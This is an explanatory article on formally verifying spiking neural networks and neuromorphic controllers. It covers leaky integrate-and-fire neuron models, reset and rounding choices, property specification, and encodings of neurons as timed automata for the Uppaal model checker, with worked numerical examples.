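# Formal verification of spiking neural networks and neuromorphic controllers

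## Spiking networks, spiking controllers and the tools for proving things about them

The units of a spiking neural network communicate through brief pulses, called spikes. In the conventional neural networks used in most machine learning, a unit takes in real numbers and outputs another real number in a single pass. A spiking unit keeps a running total of its input over time and emits a spike only when that total is high enough, so both the number and the timing of spikes can carry information. Engineers have begun to use spiking networks to control drones and other robots, mainly because special-purpose chips can run them on very little power.

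Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows. For a spiking controller, the property might be that a motor command never leaves a safe range, or that a pendulum stays close to upright.

### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking network is a directed graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are synapses. Each synapse has a weight that scales the spikes passing along it. Positive weights push the receiving neuron towards firing and negative weights hold it back. A neuron's membrane potential is the running total of its weighted inputs, and the neuron fires when this potential reaches a threshold. The potential leaks away between inputs, so old spikes count for less than new ones. Many models add a refractory period after each spike, during which incoming spikes have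 no effect. The sequence of spikes on one synapse is a spike train, which in discrete time is a string of 0s and 1s.

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron is the usual choice for verification because it is simple and still has all of these parts. De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata*, write its update in discrete steps as

p(t) = w₁x₁(t) + … + wₘxₘ(t) + λ·p(t−1)

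Here p(t) is the potential at step t, xᵢ(t) is 1 if a spike arrives on synapse i at that step and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that synapse. The leak factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential that stays from one step to the next, so λ = 1 means no leak. The neuron fires at step t if p(t) is at least the threshold θ. After a spike the potential resets, so the last term of the formula is dropped at the following step. Other variants reset differently or allow spikes with an integer size.

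For example, a neuron might have one synapse of weight 0.6, a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, and receive one spike at every step.

| Step | New input | Carried over | Potential | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1.05 | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 (after reset) | 0.6 | no |

From here the cycle repeats, and the neuron fires every third step. A refractory period of two steps would lengthen the cycle to five steps.

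Small changes in the input can have large effects. If the input spike at step 2 is missing, the potential over steps 1 to 5 is 0.6, 0.3, 0.75, 0.975 and 1.0875, and the first output spike comes at step 5. The potential at step 4 is only 0.025 below the threshold, but this delays the spike by a whole step. Much of the difficulty in verifying spiking networks comes from this jump at the threshold, because a change too small to matter in a conventional network can create, delete or move a spike.

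If the weight is 0.5, the potential rises through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the neuron never fires for any input.

### Putting numbers into spikes

Rate coding represents a value by the number of spikes in a window. Over 12 time steps of constant input, the neuron with weight 0.6 fires four times, while a neuron with weight 0.7 reaches the threshold at every second step and fires six times. If a neuron can fire at most once per step, its spike count over T steps can take only T + 1 values (0 to T), so finer distinctions require more steps.

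Temporal coding represents a value by when a spike occurs, often by the first spike alone. The same two neurons also differ under this scheme, with first spikes at step 3 and step 2. Using the first spike can give an answer sooner than counting spikes, but the answer then depends entirely on the timing of that one spike. De Maria and colleagues list further schemes, such as the order in which spikes arrive, and use "timing coding" to mean the gap between two successive spikes rather than the time of the first. A claim about a "temporally coded" network could therefore refer to either quantity.

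### Closing the loop

In control engineering, the physical system being controlled is called the plant. The controller measures what the plant is doing and sends it commands. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller and plant this way. The two form a closed loop in which each command changes the plant, and therefore the next measurement and the next command. As a result, a small error in one command can die away or grow.

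Sensors and motors mostly deal in continuous quantities, so a spiking controller needs a way to turn measurements into spikes and spikes into control inputs. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (Petri, Scheres and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, which uses two neurons. One accumulates the plant's measured output while it is positive, and the other accumulates its size while it is negative. When either neuron's potential reaches its threshold, the controller sends the plant a pulse of fixed size, upwards or downwards depending on which neuron fired. Between pulses the plant runs without any control input. Because the pulse size is fixed, the controller can adjust the strength of its action only by changing when the pulses occur.

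Robots more often need a smooth command. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-gram butterfly-like robot that flies untethered under the control of two onboard spiking networks. The first network, with 300 neurons, receives motion-sensor readings directly as input current and estimates the robot's attitude. The second, with 130 neurons, turns that estimate into a correction to the wing stroke. The command at each step is a weighted sum of the output spikes. The whole chain runs 100 times a second on an ordinary microcontroller that costs about five dollars.

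Engineers often prefer to run such a network on neuromorphic hardware, chips with many small cores that work mainly when a spike arrives. A silent neuron then requires almost no computation, which could keep energy use low and reactions quick. In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) flew a small drone past obstacles to a target, running the navigation network on Loihi, an Intel research chip. The drone reached its target in seven of ten indoor trials and nine of ten outdoor ones. Each run of the navigation network used 0.81 millijoules on Loihi, against 3.02 to 6.55 for a conventional counterpart on a small Nvidia board, excluding the power each device draws when idle. However, Loihi was slower, at 172 runs per second against 649 or more. It was also in a separate computer linked to the drone by radio, while the drone's Nvidia board still handled the vision.

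Claims of low energy use are on the whole better supported than claims of speed. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) compares two measurements of one steering network on Intel's second-generation chip. The energy per image was nearly the same, but one setup took 2.50 milliseconds and the other 65.4, which the paper attributes to input, output and other system overheads. Saving energy also does not guarantee that the controller still behaves as before. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), Stewart, Leontie and colleagues converted a conventional controller for a free-flying space robot into a spiking one. Energy per decision fell from 0.217 joules on a workstation graphics card to 0.013 on the chip, but in simulated manoeuvres to random goals, the robot ended on average 0.40 metres from its goal with the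 spiking controller and 0.06 metres with the original. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of navigation for very small drones, still classes neuromorphic flight control as an emerging technology.

### What a proof adds to testing

Twenty flights are good evidence that a drone can reach its target, but much weaker evidence that it will never do something dangerous, because each flight tests only one sequence of inputs. A network with 20 input synapses that runs for 10 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible input patterns, roughly 10⁶⁰. Testing can cover only a negligible share of them, while a proof covers them all.

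A controller can perform well on average over test data and still produce unsafe outputs. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a spiking controller for a double pendulum that met its accuracy target on sampled inputs after three time steps, although a formal check showed that its output could leave the safe range. With four steps, it passed both tests. Simulation is still useful because it takes less compute than proof, so their procedure first simulates the controller to look for a violation and runs the proof step only if it finds none.

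A proof holds only for the inputs in its stated set and for the model as written. The neuron with weight 0.5 provably never fires under its equation, but in the 64-bit floating-point arithmetic of an ordinary computer, its potential rounds up to exactly 1 at step 54 and it fires. A chip or a plant can also differ from its model. Jiang and colleagues attributed their failed flights mainly to the camera's narrow field of view and poor depth data, and a proof about the navigation network alone would not have addressed either problem.

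A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete case where the property fails.

Suppose we want to prove that a neuron with leak factor λ = 0.5 and threshold 1 never fires. One quick method is to compute w/(1 − λ), the level that the potential approaches under uninterrupted input of weight w, and accept the property if this level is below the threshold. For a weight of 0.4 the level is 0.8, so the property is proven. For a weight of 0.5 the level is exactly 1, so the method cannot prove the property even though it is true. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Another quick method is to simulate three steps of constant input and accept the property if the neuron does not fire. With a weight of 0.55 the potential after three steps is 0.9625,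 so the method accepts the property, but the neuron fires at step 4. This method is unsound, though it would be sound for the weaker claim that the neuron does not fire within three steps.

An incomplete method can still be very useful, because failing to reach a verdict only wastes time. An unsound method can find bugs but cannot certify that there are none.

### The tools

**Model checking** treats a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them. The user writes a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually", and the checker explores every state that the system can reach. One such property is that every input spike eventually leads to an output spike. The neuron with weight 0.6 violates it, and the checker would return a run in which a single spike arrives and the potential then leaks away. Timed automata add clocks, so that properties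 can mention durations. De Maria and colleagues use Uppaal, a model checker for such automata. Probabilistic model checkers compute how likely an event is. All of these checkers are limited by the number of states, which multiplies with each neuron. With ten possible potentials each, 20 neurons give 10²⁰ combinations, although a checker may not have to visit all of them.

**SMT solving** (short for satisfiability modulo theories) turns the question into a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The user writes out the network step by step, with variables for each neuron at each time step, and adds the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds. Consider whether the neuron with weight 0.6 can fire within three steps when at most two input spikes arrive. It can reach at most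 0.6 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2, so only step 3 matters, where firing requires

0.15x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2

and each x equal to 0 or 1. No choice works, because the left side reaches 0.9 at most. For a real network the solver has to search through combinations of spikes and silences, ruling out large groups of them at a time, and in bad cases the search grows exponentially.

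**Mixed-integer linear programming** (MILP) handles much the same constraints with methods from optimization. Every constraint must be linear, and some variables, here the spikes, must be whole numbers. The solver first lets the spikes take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an outer bound on the answer. If that bound settles the question, as the 0.9 does above, the solver can stop. Otherwise it fixes some spike at 0 or 1 and tries again on each branch. Because MILP optimizes, it can also compute the largest command a controller can ever issue. Solvers such as Gurobi, which Gupta and colleagues use, calculate in floating point and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so a property that holds by a very small margin is worth checking again.

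**Proof assistants** such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean leave more of the work to people. The user writes the definitions and guides the argument, and a small trusted program checks every step. The resulting proof can cover infinitely many cases. For the neuron with weight 0.5, the proof is by induction. If the potential is below 1 at one step, then at the next it is at most 0.5 plus half its previous value, which is still below 1, so it stays below 1 forever. Unrolling the network step by step for a solver would establish this only up to a chosen number of steps. The human work required for a proof rises steeply once a circuit has more than a few neurons or an irregular shape.

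**Hybrid-systems analysis** includes the plant in the model. A hybrid system combines continuous change, such as a pendulum moving according to differential equations, with instantaneous change, such as a spike. One family of tools computes a region certain to contain every state that the closed loop can reach. If that region contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe. If it does contain one, the loop may still be safe, because the region can include states that the loop never reaches. No algorithm can settle such questions for all hybrid systems, so sound tools must be incomplete in general. The other main approach is to prove stability by hand, typically by showing that some measure of the distance from the target must shrink. A controller that acts only in pulses of fixed size usually cannot hold an unstable plant exactly still, so Petri and colleagues prove practical stability, which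 guarantees that the state enters a small region around the target and stays there.

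## Fixing the neuron model and stating the property

Before running any of these tools, the user must specify exactly how the neuron behaves and what the network should guarantee. A small difference in either can reverse the verification result.

### The reset

After a spike, some models reset the membrane potential to zero, while others subtract the threshold and keep the remainder. The table shows both versions of a neuron with weight 0.8, no leak and threshold 1 that receives a spike at every step.

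| Step | Potential, reset to zero | Fires? | Potential, reset by subtraction | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | no |
| 2 | 1.6 | yes | 1.6 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | no | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| 4 | 1.6 | yes | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | yes |

Reset to zero gives two spikes in five steps, and reset by subtraction gives four. The fourth spike occurs at step 5, when the potential exactly equals the threshold, so reset by subtraction gives only three spikes if the model requires the potential to exceed the threshold.

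Engineers often build a spiking network by converting a conventional one, so that each neuron's firing rate approximates the output of a conventional unit. In *Theory and Tools for the Conversion of Analog to Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Rueckauer, Lungu and colleagues calculated the error in this rate under each reset. In the example, the target is 0.8 spikes per step. Reset to zero gives 0.5 however long the network runs, because the neuron discards the same excess of 0.6 at every spike. Under subtraction, the error is the leftover potential divided by the number of steps T, so it shrinks as T grows. Gupta and colleagues use subtraction for their converted controllers, and *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) still uses it to keep the remainder.

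The reset also affects which theorems are true. De Maria and colleagues prove that their neuron, which resets to zero, has no memory of anything before its last spike. Constant input therefore produces evenly spaced spikes, two steps apart in the example. With reset by subtraction, the neuron keeps a different remainder after each spike, and the gaps are one, one, one and then two steps. A theorem that spikes always come two steps apart would therefore hold only for the neuron that resets to zero.

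In continuous time, the two resets give the same result. The neurons of Petri and colleagues accumulate their input smoothly, so the potential is exactly at the threshold when they fire, and both resets leave it at zero. If an engineer runs the same controller in discrete steps and keeps the reset to zero, the reset again discards any excess above the threshold. The controller then pushes the plant less hard than the proof assumes.

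### Leak, spike size, delay and arithmetic

Even the order of operations within a time step can change a neuron's output. In *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023) ran one LIF neuron on a range of simulators and chips. All of them produced the same number of output spikes, but two simulators produced them at different times because they test the threshold before applying the leak. With other parameters, the order can determine whether the neuron fires at all. The earlier neuron, with weight 0.6, leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1, fires every third step if the leak applies only to the stored potential. If the leak also applies to the new input, the potential approaches 0.6 and the neuron never fires.

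Gupta and colleagues allow a spike to have an integer size, equal to the number of whole thresholds in the potential. With weight 2.3, threshold 1 and no leak, such a neuron emits spikes of size 2, 2, 2, 3 and 2 in five steps, a total of 11 from an input of 11.5. An all-or-nothing neuron can emit only five spikes in that time, while its potential accumulates. A proof about a neuron with integer-sized spikes therefore does not apply to a chip that sends only all-or-nothing spikes.

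Models also differ in how they treat negative potentials. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) presents CogSpike, a program for building and checking small probabilistic networks. CogSpike raises any negative potential to zero, whereas the encoding of Gupta and colleagues lets it stay negative. If a neuron with threshold 1 and no leak receives inputs of −1 and then +1, its potential reaches the threshold in CogSpike but only returns to zero in theirs.

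Models treat spike delay differently. De Maria and colleagues let spikes travel instantly, while *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) adds one step of delay per layer. Pedersen and colleagues found that Loihi 2 fires one step later than most of the other platforms, and they argue that this matters only if the absolute time of a spike carries information. That may be right for a classifier, but a delay of one step can make a control loop unstable. Suppose each command removes 1.5 times the current error, so that x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.5x(t). The error then halves in size at every step. If the command arrives one step late, x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.5x(t−1), and the error oscillates and grows by about 22 percent per step on average.

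Rounding can also change whether a neuron fires. De Maria and colleagues define their neuron with rational weights, but their automaton stores whole-number potentials and rounds the leaked part down. With weight 1, leak factor 0.9 and threshold 5, the exact potential starts at 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and reaches the threshold at step 7. The rounded potential stays at 1 forever because 0.9 rounds down to 0. Multiplying the weight and threshold by 100 restores the spike at step 7, but gives the model checker many more states to explore.

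CogSpike also rounds the weights to shrink the model further. At its coarse setting of −3 to 3, a weight of 80 and a threshold of 80 become 2 and 3, so a neuron that should fire doesn't. Rounding can also make a neuron fire when it shouldn't, as when two weights of 50 become 2 each and a threshold of 120 becomes 4. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that the rounded and original models disagree only near the threshold, and that no rounding coarse enough to be useful removes every disagreement.

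| Work | Reset | Leak | Spikes | Delay | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Maria and colleagues | to zero | yes | all-or-nothing | none | potentials rounded down |
| Seong and colleagues | by subtraction, though the encoding tracks only first spikes | none in the encoding | all-or-nothing | one step per layer | exact |
| Gupta and colleagues | by subtraction | optional | integer-sized | none | real-valued |
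| Zandian Jazi and colleagues | to zero | yes | all-or-nothing, fired with a set probability | one step | small integers |
| Petri and colleagues | to zero | none | pulses of fixed size | none | exact, in continuous time |

In practice, the chip often determines these choices. According to *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), hardware-specific neuron models typically constrain the controllers deployed on neuromorphic hardware. A mismatch between the model and the device can greatly reduce performance. When Pedersen and colleagues moved a trained Braille-reading network, with reset to zero, between platforms, it scored 95.0 percent in one simulator and 48.6 percent on Loihi 2. Someone verifying a controller should therefore start from the rules of the device that will run it, or prove separately that the device and the model agree.

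### What a property can say about a controller

The simplest properties describe one neuron. De Maria and colleagues prove, for example, that two spikes of a neuron are never closer together than one accumulation period d (the window over which it adds up input) plus one refractory period r. In temporal logic, A means "on every run" and G means "at every step", so the property is

AG(spike → s ≥ d + r)

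where s is the time since the previous spike. This is a good test of whether the model behaves like a neuron, but it says almost nothing about what a controller will do.

One property to verify is that a particular output neuron never fires. If output k drives a motor in reverse, AG ¬spikeₖ means that the controller never commands reverse. For networks that fire at random, Zandian Jazi and colleagues write this property as P≥1[G(y = 0)], meaning that with probability 1 the output y is zero at every step. Both formulas also hold for a network in which no neuron ever fires.

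Local robustness concerns decisions. In the version of Seong and colleagues, each input neuron fires once, at time sₙ, and the output neuron that fires first determines the decision. If the network chooses y on the original input, the property is

for all s′ with Σ|s′ₙ − sₙ| ≤ Δ, and all outputs k ≠ y: fₖ(s′) > f_y(s′)

where fₖ is the first spike time of output k and Δ is the total shift allowed across all the inputs. A tie counts as a failure. The property covers the neighbourhood of one input, so a network can be robust there and fragile elsewhere.

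An output range covers a whole region of inputs. For a set X of possible measurements, it requires

for all x in X: l ≤ out(x) ≤ u

Gupta and colleagues define out(x) as the average command over T steps. Their property is the first of these to limit the size of a command, but it still applies to each decision separately.

Closed-loop safety brings in the plant. From any starting state in a set X₀, the plant must never enter an unsafe set U:

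for all x(0) in X₀ and all t ≥ 0: x(t) ∉ U

According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), people often check this with the reachable-region method described earlier. Many such checks stop at a fixed time and guarantee nothing beyond it.

Closed-loop stability says where the plant ends up. Scheres, Steur and Heemels (2026), in *Towards Design of Efficient Neuromorphic Controllers*, restate the earlier result of Petri and colleagues as

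|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γα

The term β depends on the initial distance from the target and decays over time. The remaining term, γα, is the radius of the region in which the state finally stays. The factor γ depends on the plant and the conventional controller that the spiking one imitates, and α depends on the spike sizes. For the unstable plant ẋ = x + u and the conventional controller u = −2x, γ is 2. With spikes of size 0.1, α is 0.2 and the state settles within 0.4 of the target. If all membrane potentials start at zero, α falls to 0.1 and the radius to 0.2, so the specification should include the neurons' starting state.

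A stable loop can still be unsafe, because the state may move away from the target before it returns. The loop is safe if the whole right-hand side of the inequality stays too small for the state to reach U.

### The never-fires bound in full

Suppose one synapse of positive weight w delivers a spike at every step, the potential starts at zero and the leak factor λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. No reset happens before the first output spike, so until then

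p(t) = w + λw + λ²w + … + λᵗ⁻¹w = w(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)

Since 1 − λᵗ is below 1, the potential stays strictly below w/(1 − λ). If w/(1 − λ) ≤ θ, the neuron never fires.

The result also covers irregular input, because removing a spike can only lower the potential. With several synapses, w becomes the sum of the positive weights. The potential can also start at a nonzero value p₀. The formula then becomes λᵗp₀ + (1 − λᵗ)·w/(1 − λ), a weighted average of p₀ and the limit. If p₀ is below the threshold and the limit does not exceed it, the potential stays below the threshold.

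De Maria and colleagues prove the same bound for their automaton, where it survives rounding down because rounding can only lower the potential. Their statement also allows a leak factor of 0, but it fails there if w equals θ, because the neuron fires at once. The reverse claim can fail when the potential is rounded down. Zandian Jazi and colleagues state that a neuron under constant input can fire exactly when w > θ(1 − λ), because its potential then builds towards w/(1 − λ). The rounding example above meets this condition, since 1 is greater than 0.5. But their update rule also rounds down, so the potential stays at 1 instead of building towards 10.

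As a temporal-logic formula the property is AG(p < θ), with no limit on time. A bounded version asks a solver for values that satisfy

p₀ = 0, pₜ = w·xₜ + λ·pₜ₋₁ and xₜ ∈ {0, 1} for t = 1, …, T, with pₜ ≥ θ for at least one t

If no such values exist, the neuron does not fire within T steps. This is weaker than showing that it never fires, because the first spike may come at step T + 1 or later. The earlier neuron with λ = 0.5, θ = 1 and weight 0.55 first fires at step 4. With a weight of 0.505 it first fires at step 7, and with 0.5005 at step 10. For any T, there is a weight slightly above 0.5 with which the neuron passes the check but fires later.

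A bounded proof can still be enough for a controller. Gupta and colleagues run the network for T steps per decision and start every potential at zero, so a proof over T steps covers every decision, as long as the device resets its potentials to zero between decisions. If it carries them over, the proof covers only the first decision.

For the single neuron, a small change to the query removes the time limit. The engineer allows any starting potential below θ, rather than fixing p₀ = 0, and asks the solver whether one step can reach θ. It cannot if w + λθ ≤ θ, which is the same bound as before. This is the induction step from the earlier proof for weight 0.5. A network usually takes more work, because the engineer has to find a joint condition on all the potentials that each step preserves.

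### How a specification goes wrong

A controller that always commands zero is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its output, and it satisfies every output range that includes zero. But it lets an upright pendulum fall over. Properties of the network alone cannot rule out this failure because they don't describe how the pendulum moves.

The same gap affects more realistic claims. Gupta and colleagues reason that a spiking controller is safe if its outputs stay within the range of a conventional controller already known to be safe. But for their linear inverted pendulum, that range is about −15.5 to 15.3, so a controller that pushed left whenever it should push right could stay within it. Their separate accuracy test would probably catch such a large error, but only on sampled inputs. They also derive the range from a single round of control and leave the full loop to future work.

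The set of allowed perturbations can also be wrong. In most of their experiments, Seong and colleagues set Δ = 1, which lets one input spike move by one step. A uniform delay is one of the likelier faults, but a sensor that reports everything one step late moves every spike. With ten inputs, the total shift is then 10, so the proof does not apply. They also assume that every input neuron fires exactly once, which excludes lost and spurious spikes.

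For rate coding, the corresponding set allows up to Δ spikes to appear or vanish anywhere in the input. If the encoder draws spikes at random, a second encoding of the same image can fall outside this set. When an input has a 50 percent chance of spiking at each step, two encodings differ at half the steps on average. For ten such inputs over ten steps, Δ would have to be about 50 to cover the encoder's randomness alone.

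An input set can also be too large. Free flipping allows two spikes closer together than a sensor could send them, so the solver may return a counterexample that cannot occur. De Maria and colleagues avoid this with an input model in which spikes arrive at arbitrary times but always at least a stated interval apart. An engineer can read that interval off the sensor's data sheet, whereas a value for Δ usually has to come from recordings of how the sensor fails.

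## Encoding neurons, networks and plants as timed automata

A spiking neuron collects input for a while, fires or stays silent, and then rests. Timed automata can describe this cycle almost directly, and Uppaal can check the resulting model.

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, one of which is the starting point, and a finite set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. Edges connect the locations. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the automaton to take the edge, and a reset, which sets a clock to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there, so the automaton has to leave before the invariant becomes false. If a location has the invariant t ≤ 5 and its only exit has the guard t ≥ 3, the automaton leaves at some moment between 3 and 5, and the model checker checks every such moment.

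Several automata can run in parallel and communicate over channels. When one sends on a broadcast channel, every automaton with an enabled receiving edge must take that edge at the same instant. The sender never waits for a receiver, so an automaton with no receiving edge in its current location misses the signal.

Uppaal adds bounded integer variables and two special kinds of location, urgent and committed. Time cannot pass while an automaton is in either kind, and the automaton must leave a committed location before anything else happens.

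### The neuron

De Maria and colleagues give each neuron three locations, called Accumulate, Decide and Wait, and one clock t. The variable a holds the weighted input of the current accumulation period, and p holds the potential at the end of the previous one. As before, d is the length of the accumulation period and r the length of the refractory period.

| From | Condition | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
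| Accumulate | a spike arrives on synapse i | a := a + wᵢ | Accumulate |
| Accumulate | t = d | p := a + ⌊λp⌋, t := 0 | Decide |
| Decide | p < θ | a := 0 | Accumulate |
| Decide | p ≥ θ | broadcast a spike | Wait |
| Wait | t = r | a := 0, p := 0, t := 0 | Accumulate |

The invariants t ≤ d and t ≤ r limit how long the automaton can stay in Accumulate and Wait, respectively. Decide is committed, so the decision takes no time. Wait has no receiving edges, so the neuron loses any spike that arrives during its refractory period.

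Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 600, a threshold of 1000, a leak factor of 1/2, an accumulation period of d = 2 and a refractory period of r = 3, and it receives one spike in every accumulation period. Its potential is 600 at time 2, 900 at time 4 and 1050 at time 6, when it fires. It rests until time 9 and fires again at time 15. The gap between firings is three accumulation periods plus one refractory period, or 3 × 2 + 3 = 9.

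The leak acts once per period because a clock can only advance at the common rate and cannot follow an exponential decay. In *Third generation neural networks*, the 2017 master's thesis that led to this model, Ciatto first tried a version with no accumulation period. The neuron in that version updated its potential and applied the leak only when a spike arrived, so two spikes had the same combined effect whether they came a millisecond or an hour apart. Ciatto expected that version to behave poorly with irregular input and replaced it with the model above.

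The accumulation period introduces the assumption that each synapse carries at most one spike per period. If a source spikes twice in one period, the neuron adds both spikes at full weight, as though they came from different synapses.

A rebuilt model also needs the reset t := 0 at the end of the accumulation period. De Maria and colleagues describe this reset in words but omit it from their formal definition, while Ciatto's definition includes it. Without it, the clock would still equal d when the automaton returned to Accumulate, and time could never advance again. Many safety properties would then hold only because nothing further could happen. Checking whether a separate clock can reach a large value would usually expose the mistake.

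### From fractions to integers

Ciatto multiplies fractional weights by 1000 and declares each one as an integer between −1000 and 1000, so 0.6 becomes 600 and 1/3 becomes 333. The leak factor remains a fraction, with its numerator and denominator in separate variables.

Each time the model rounds the potential down, it loses less than one unit, and the leak shrinks earlier losses. The total loss therefore stays below 1/(1 − λ) units. With a leak factor λ of 0.9 and a scale of 1000, the loss is less than 10 units, or 0.01 on the original scale. A potential that should exceed the threshold by more than this will still exceed it in the model, as long as the scaled weights are exact.

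### The network

Every neuron has its own broadcast channel. To create a synapse, the engineer makes the receiving neuron listen on the sender's channel and assigns the receiver a weight for that channel. The model also has two other kinds of automaton.

Input generators produce the spikes that enter the network. One kind plays a fixed sequence, which can end with a pattern that repeats forever. Another spikes at arbitrary times, with a minimum gap between spikes. Ciatto adds a third, which emits exactly one spike in each time window, at any moment strictly inside it.

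An output consumer receives spikes from an output neuron. When a spike arrives, the consumer passes through an urgent location, resets a clock s that measures the time since that spike, and flips a Boolean variable so that queries can distinguish consecutive spikes. The consumer doesn't affect the network and only makes properties easier to write. *Spiking Neural Networks as Timed Automata*, by Ciatto, De Maria and Di Giusto, provides example models and a program that generates the Uppaal files for a network.

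Combining the automata into a network introduces a difficulty, because whether a neuron fires can depend on whether spikes from different neurons arrive in the same accumulation period. Ciatto's example network is a diamond in which the first neuron feeds the second and third, which both feed the fourth. The fourth neuron has weights 250 and 333, a threshold of 500 and a leak factor of 1/4. If both spikes arrive in the same accumulation period, its potential is 583 and it fires. If they arrive in successive periods, its potential reaches at most 333 + ⌊250/4⌋ = 395, so it does not fire.

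Suppose the second and third neurons fire at the same instant, exactly as the fourth neuron's period ends. The definitions do not fix the order of events within an instant, so the fourth neuron can receive one spike, decide not to fire, and only then receive the other. Such coincidences are common because all the periods are whole numbers. A simulation follows only one order, while the model checker explores the others too. A query that requires the fourth neuron to fire whenever the second and third fire together would therefore fail, and the engineer would have to decide whether the device can behave that way.

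Before De Maria and colleagues, Aman and Ciobanu (2016) translated spiking neural P systems into timed automata. In these systems, a model of computation, each neuron holds identical spikes and follows explicit rules for using them up. According to De Maria and colleagues, that translation represents inhibition with rules that delete spikes, whereas their own encoding uses negative weights. Aman and Ciobanu's translation also measures duration by the number of rules applied, so it has no direct counterpart to a refractory period of three milliseconds, for example.

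### What the LIF neuron can and cannot do

Before relying on an encoding, it is sensible to check that the encoded neuron behaves like a biological one. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich listed 20 characteristic responses of biological neurons to simple inputs. De Maria and colleagues examine the three that the LIF neuron should produce.

The first is tonic spiking, meaning evenly spaced output under constant input. One pair of their queries requires only that every spike eventually lead to another, which a neuron with uneven gaps would also satisfy. A stronger query checks that s = P at every spike after the first, where P is the gap taken from a simulation.

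An integrator fires when at least n of its inputs spike within one accumulation period. The query checks only the case where the generators spike at the same instant, and under the definitions as printed, it can fail even then. With two inputs of weight 1000 and a threshold of 2000, the neuron can decide whether to fire between two simultaneous spikes, as in the diamond, in which case it does not fire.

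Excitability means that stronger input brings the output spikes closer together. De Maria and colleagues prove this by hand from the gap between spikes, which is n·d + r if the neuron needs n periods to reach its threshold. Because n is a whole number, the gap shrinks in steps of d. In the earlier example, raising the weight from 600 to 650 leaves the gap unchanged, while a weight of 700 shortens it by one period.

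These hand proofs cover every choice of weights and periods, whereas a Uppaal query covers only the values in the model, so an engineer who retrains the network has to run the query again.

De Maria and colleagues also prove that their neuron cannot produce many of the remaining responses. The proofs use the lack of memory across a spike and the minimum gap of d + r, both described earlier, as well as the facts that only positive net input can make the neuron fire and that its threshold never changes. For each missing response, they propose a modified automaton.

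| Missing response | What the neuron lacks | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Phasic spiking: one spike when lasting input begins, then silence | memory across a spike | a second accumulating location that ignores positive input until the input stops |
| Bursts of closely spaced spikes | gaps shorter than d + r | extra locations that emit the rest of the burst within the refractory period |
| Spike frequency adaptation: widening gaps under constant input | memory across a spike | a refractory period that grows after each spike |
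| Spike latency: a delay between reaching the threshold and firing | a way to postpone a spike | an extra location in which the automaton waits before firing |
| Threshold variability: inhibition makes the next spike easier | a variable threshold | a threshold that changes after every period |
| Bistability: single input spikes switch steady firing on and off | a variable threshold | a threshold that switches between zero and its normal value |
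| Spiking caused by inhibition | a response to negative input | absolute values in place of signed inputs |
| Rebound spike after inhibition | a response to negative input | a threshold that drops to zero after negative input |

Bursts come in several patterns, and some of these also need memory across a spike.

Ciatto's adapting neuron returns to its original refractory period whenever its potential is below the threshold at the end of an accumulation period. The neuron with weight 600 needs three accumulation periods for each spike, so it would reset twice between spikes and never adapt. The threshold is meant to rise after excitation, but the printed rule for threshold variability has the wrong sign and lowers it. Taking the absolute value of every input turns all inhibitory synapses into excitatory ones. Ciatto's version instead takes the absolute value of the potential, so inputs of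 opposite sign can still cancel.

For verifying a controller, the impossibility results are probably more useful than the extensions. If the neurons on the chip adapt or fire in bursts, the plain LIF automaton is the wrong model, even if it satisfies every query.

### Why only small networks

The largest networks that De Maria and colleagues report have four neurons, whereas the butterfly-like robot described earlier flies with 430. One of these four-neuron networks is the diamond, and in another the neurons inhibit one another under constant input. For the second, they find weights that make the network settle by time 70 on every run, with the first neuron as the winner. A later section describes how the model checker's counterexamples guide the search for these weights. They give no run times.

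A state of the whole model consists of the location of every automaton, the value of every variable and the reading of every clock. Each added neuron multiplies the number of states, and this growth, called state explosion, is the obstacle to verification.

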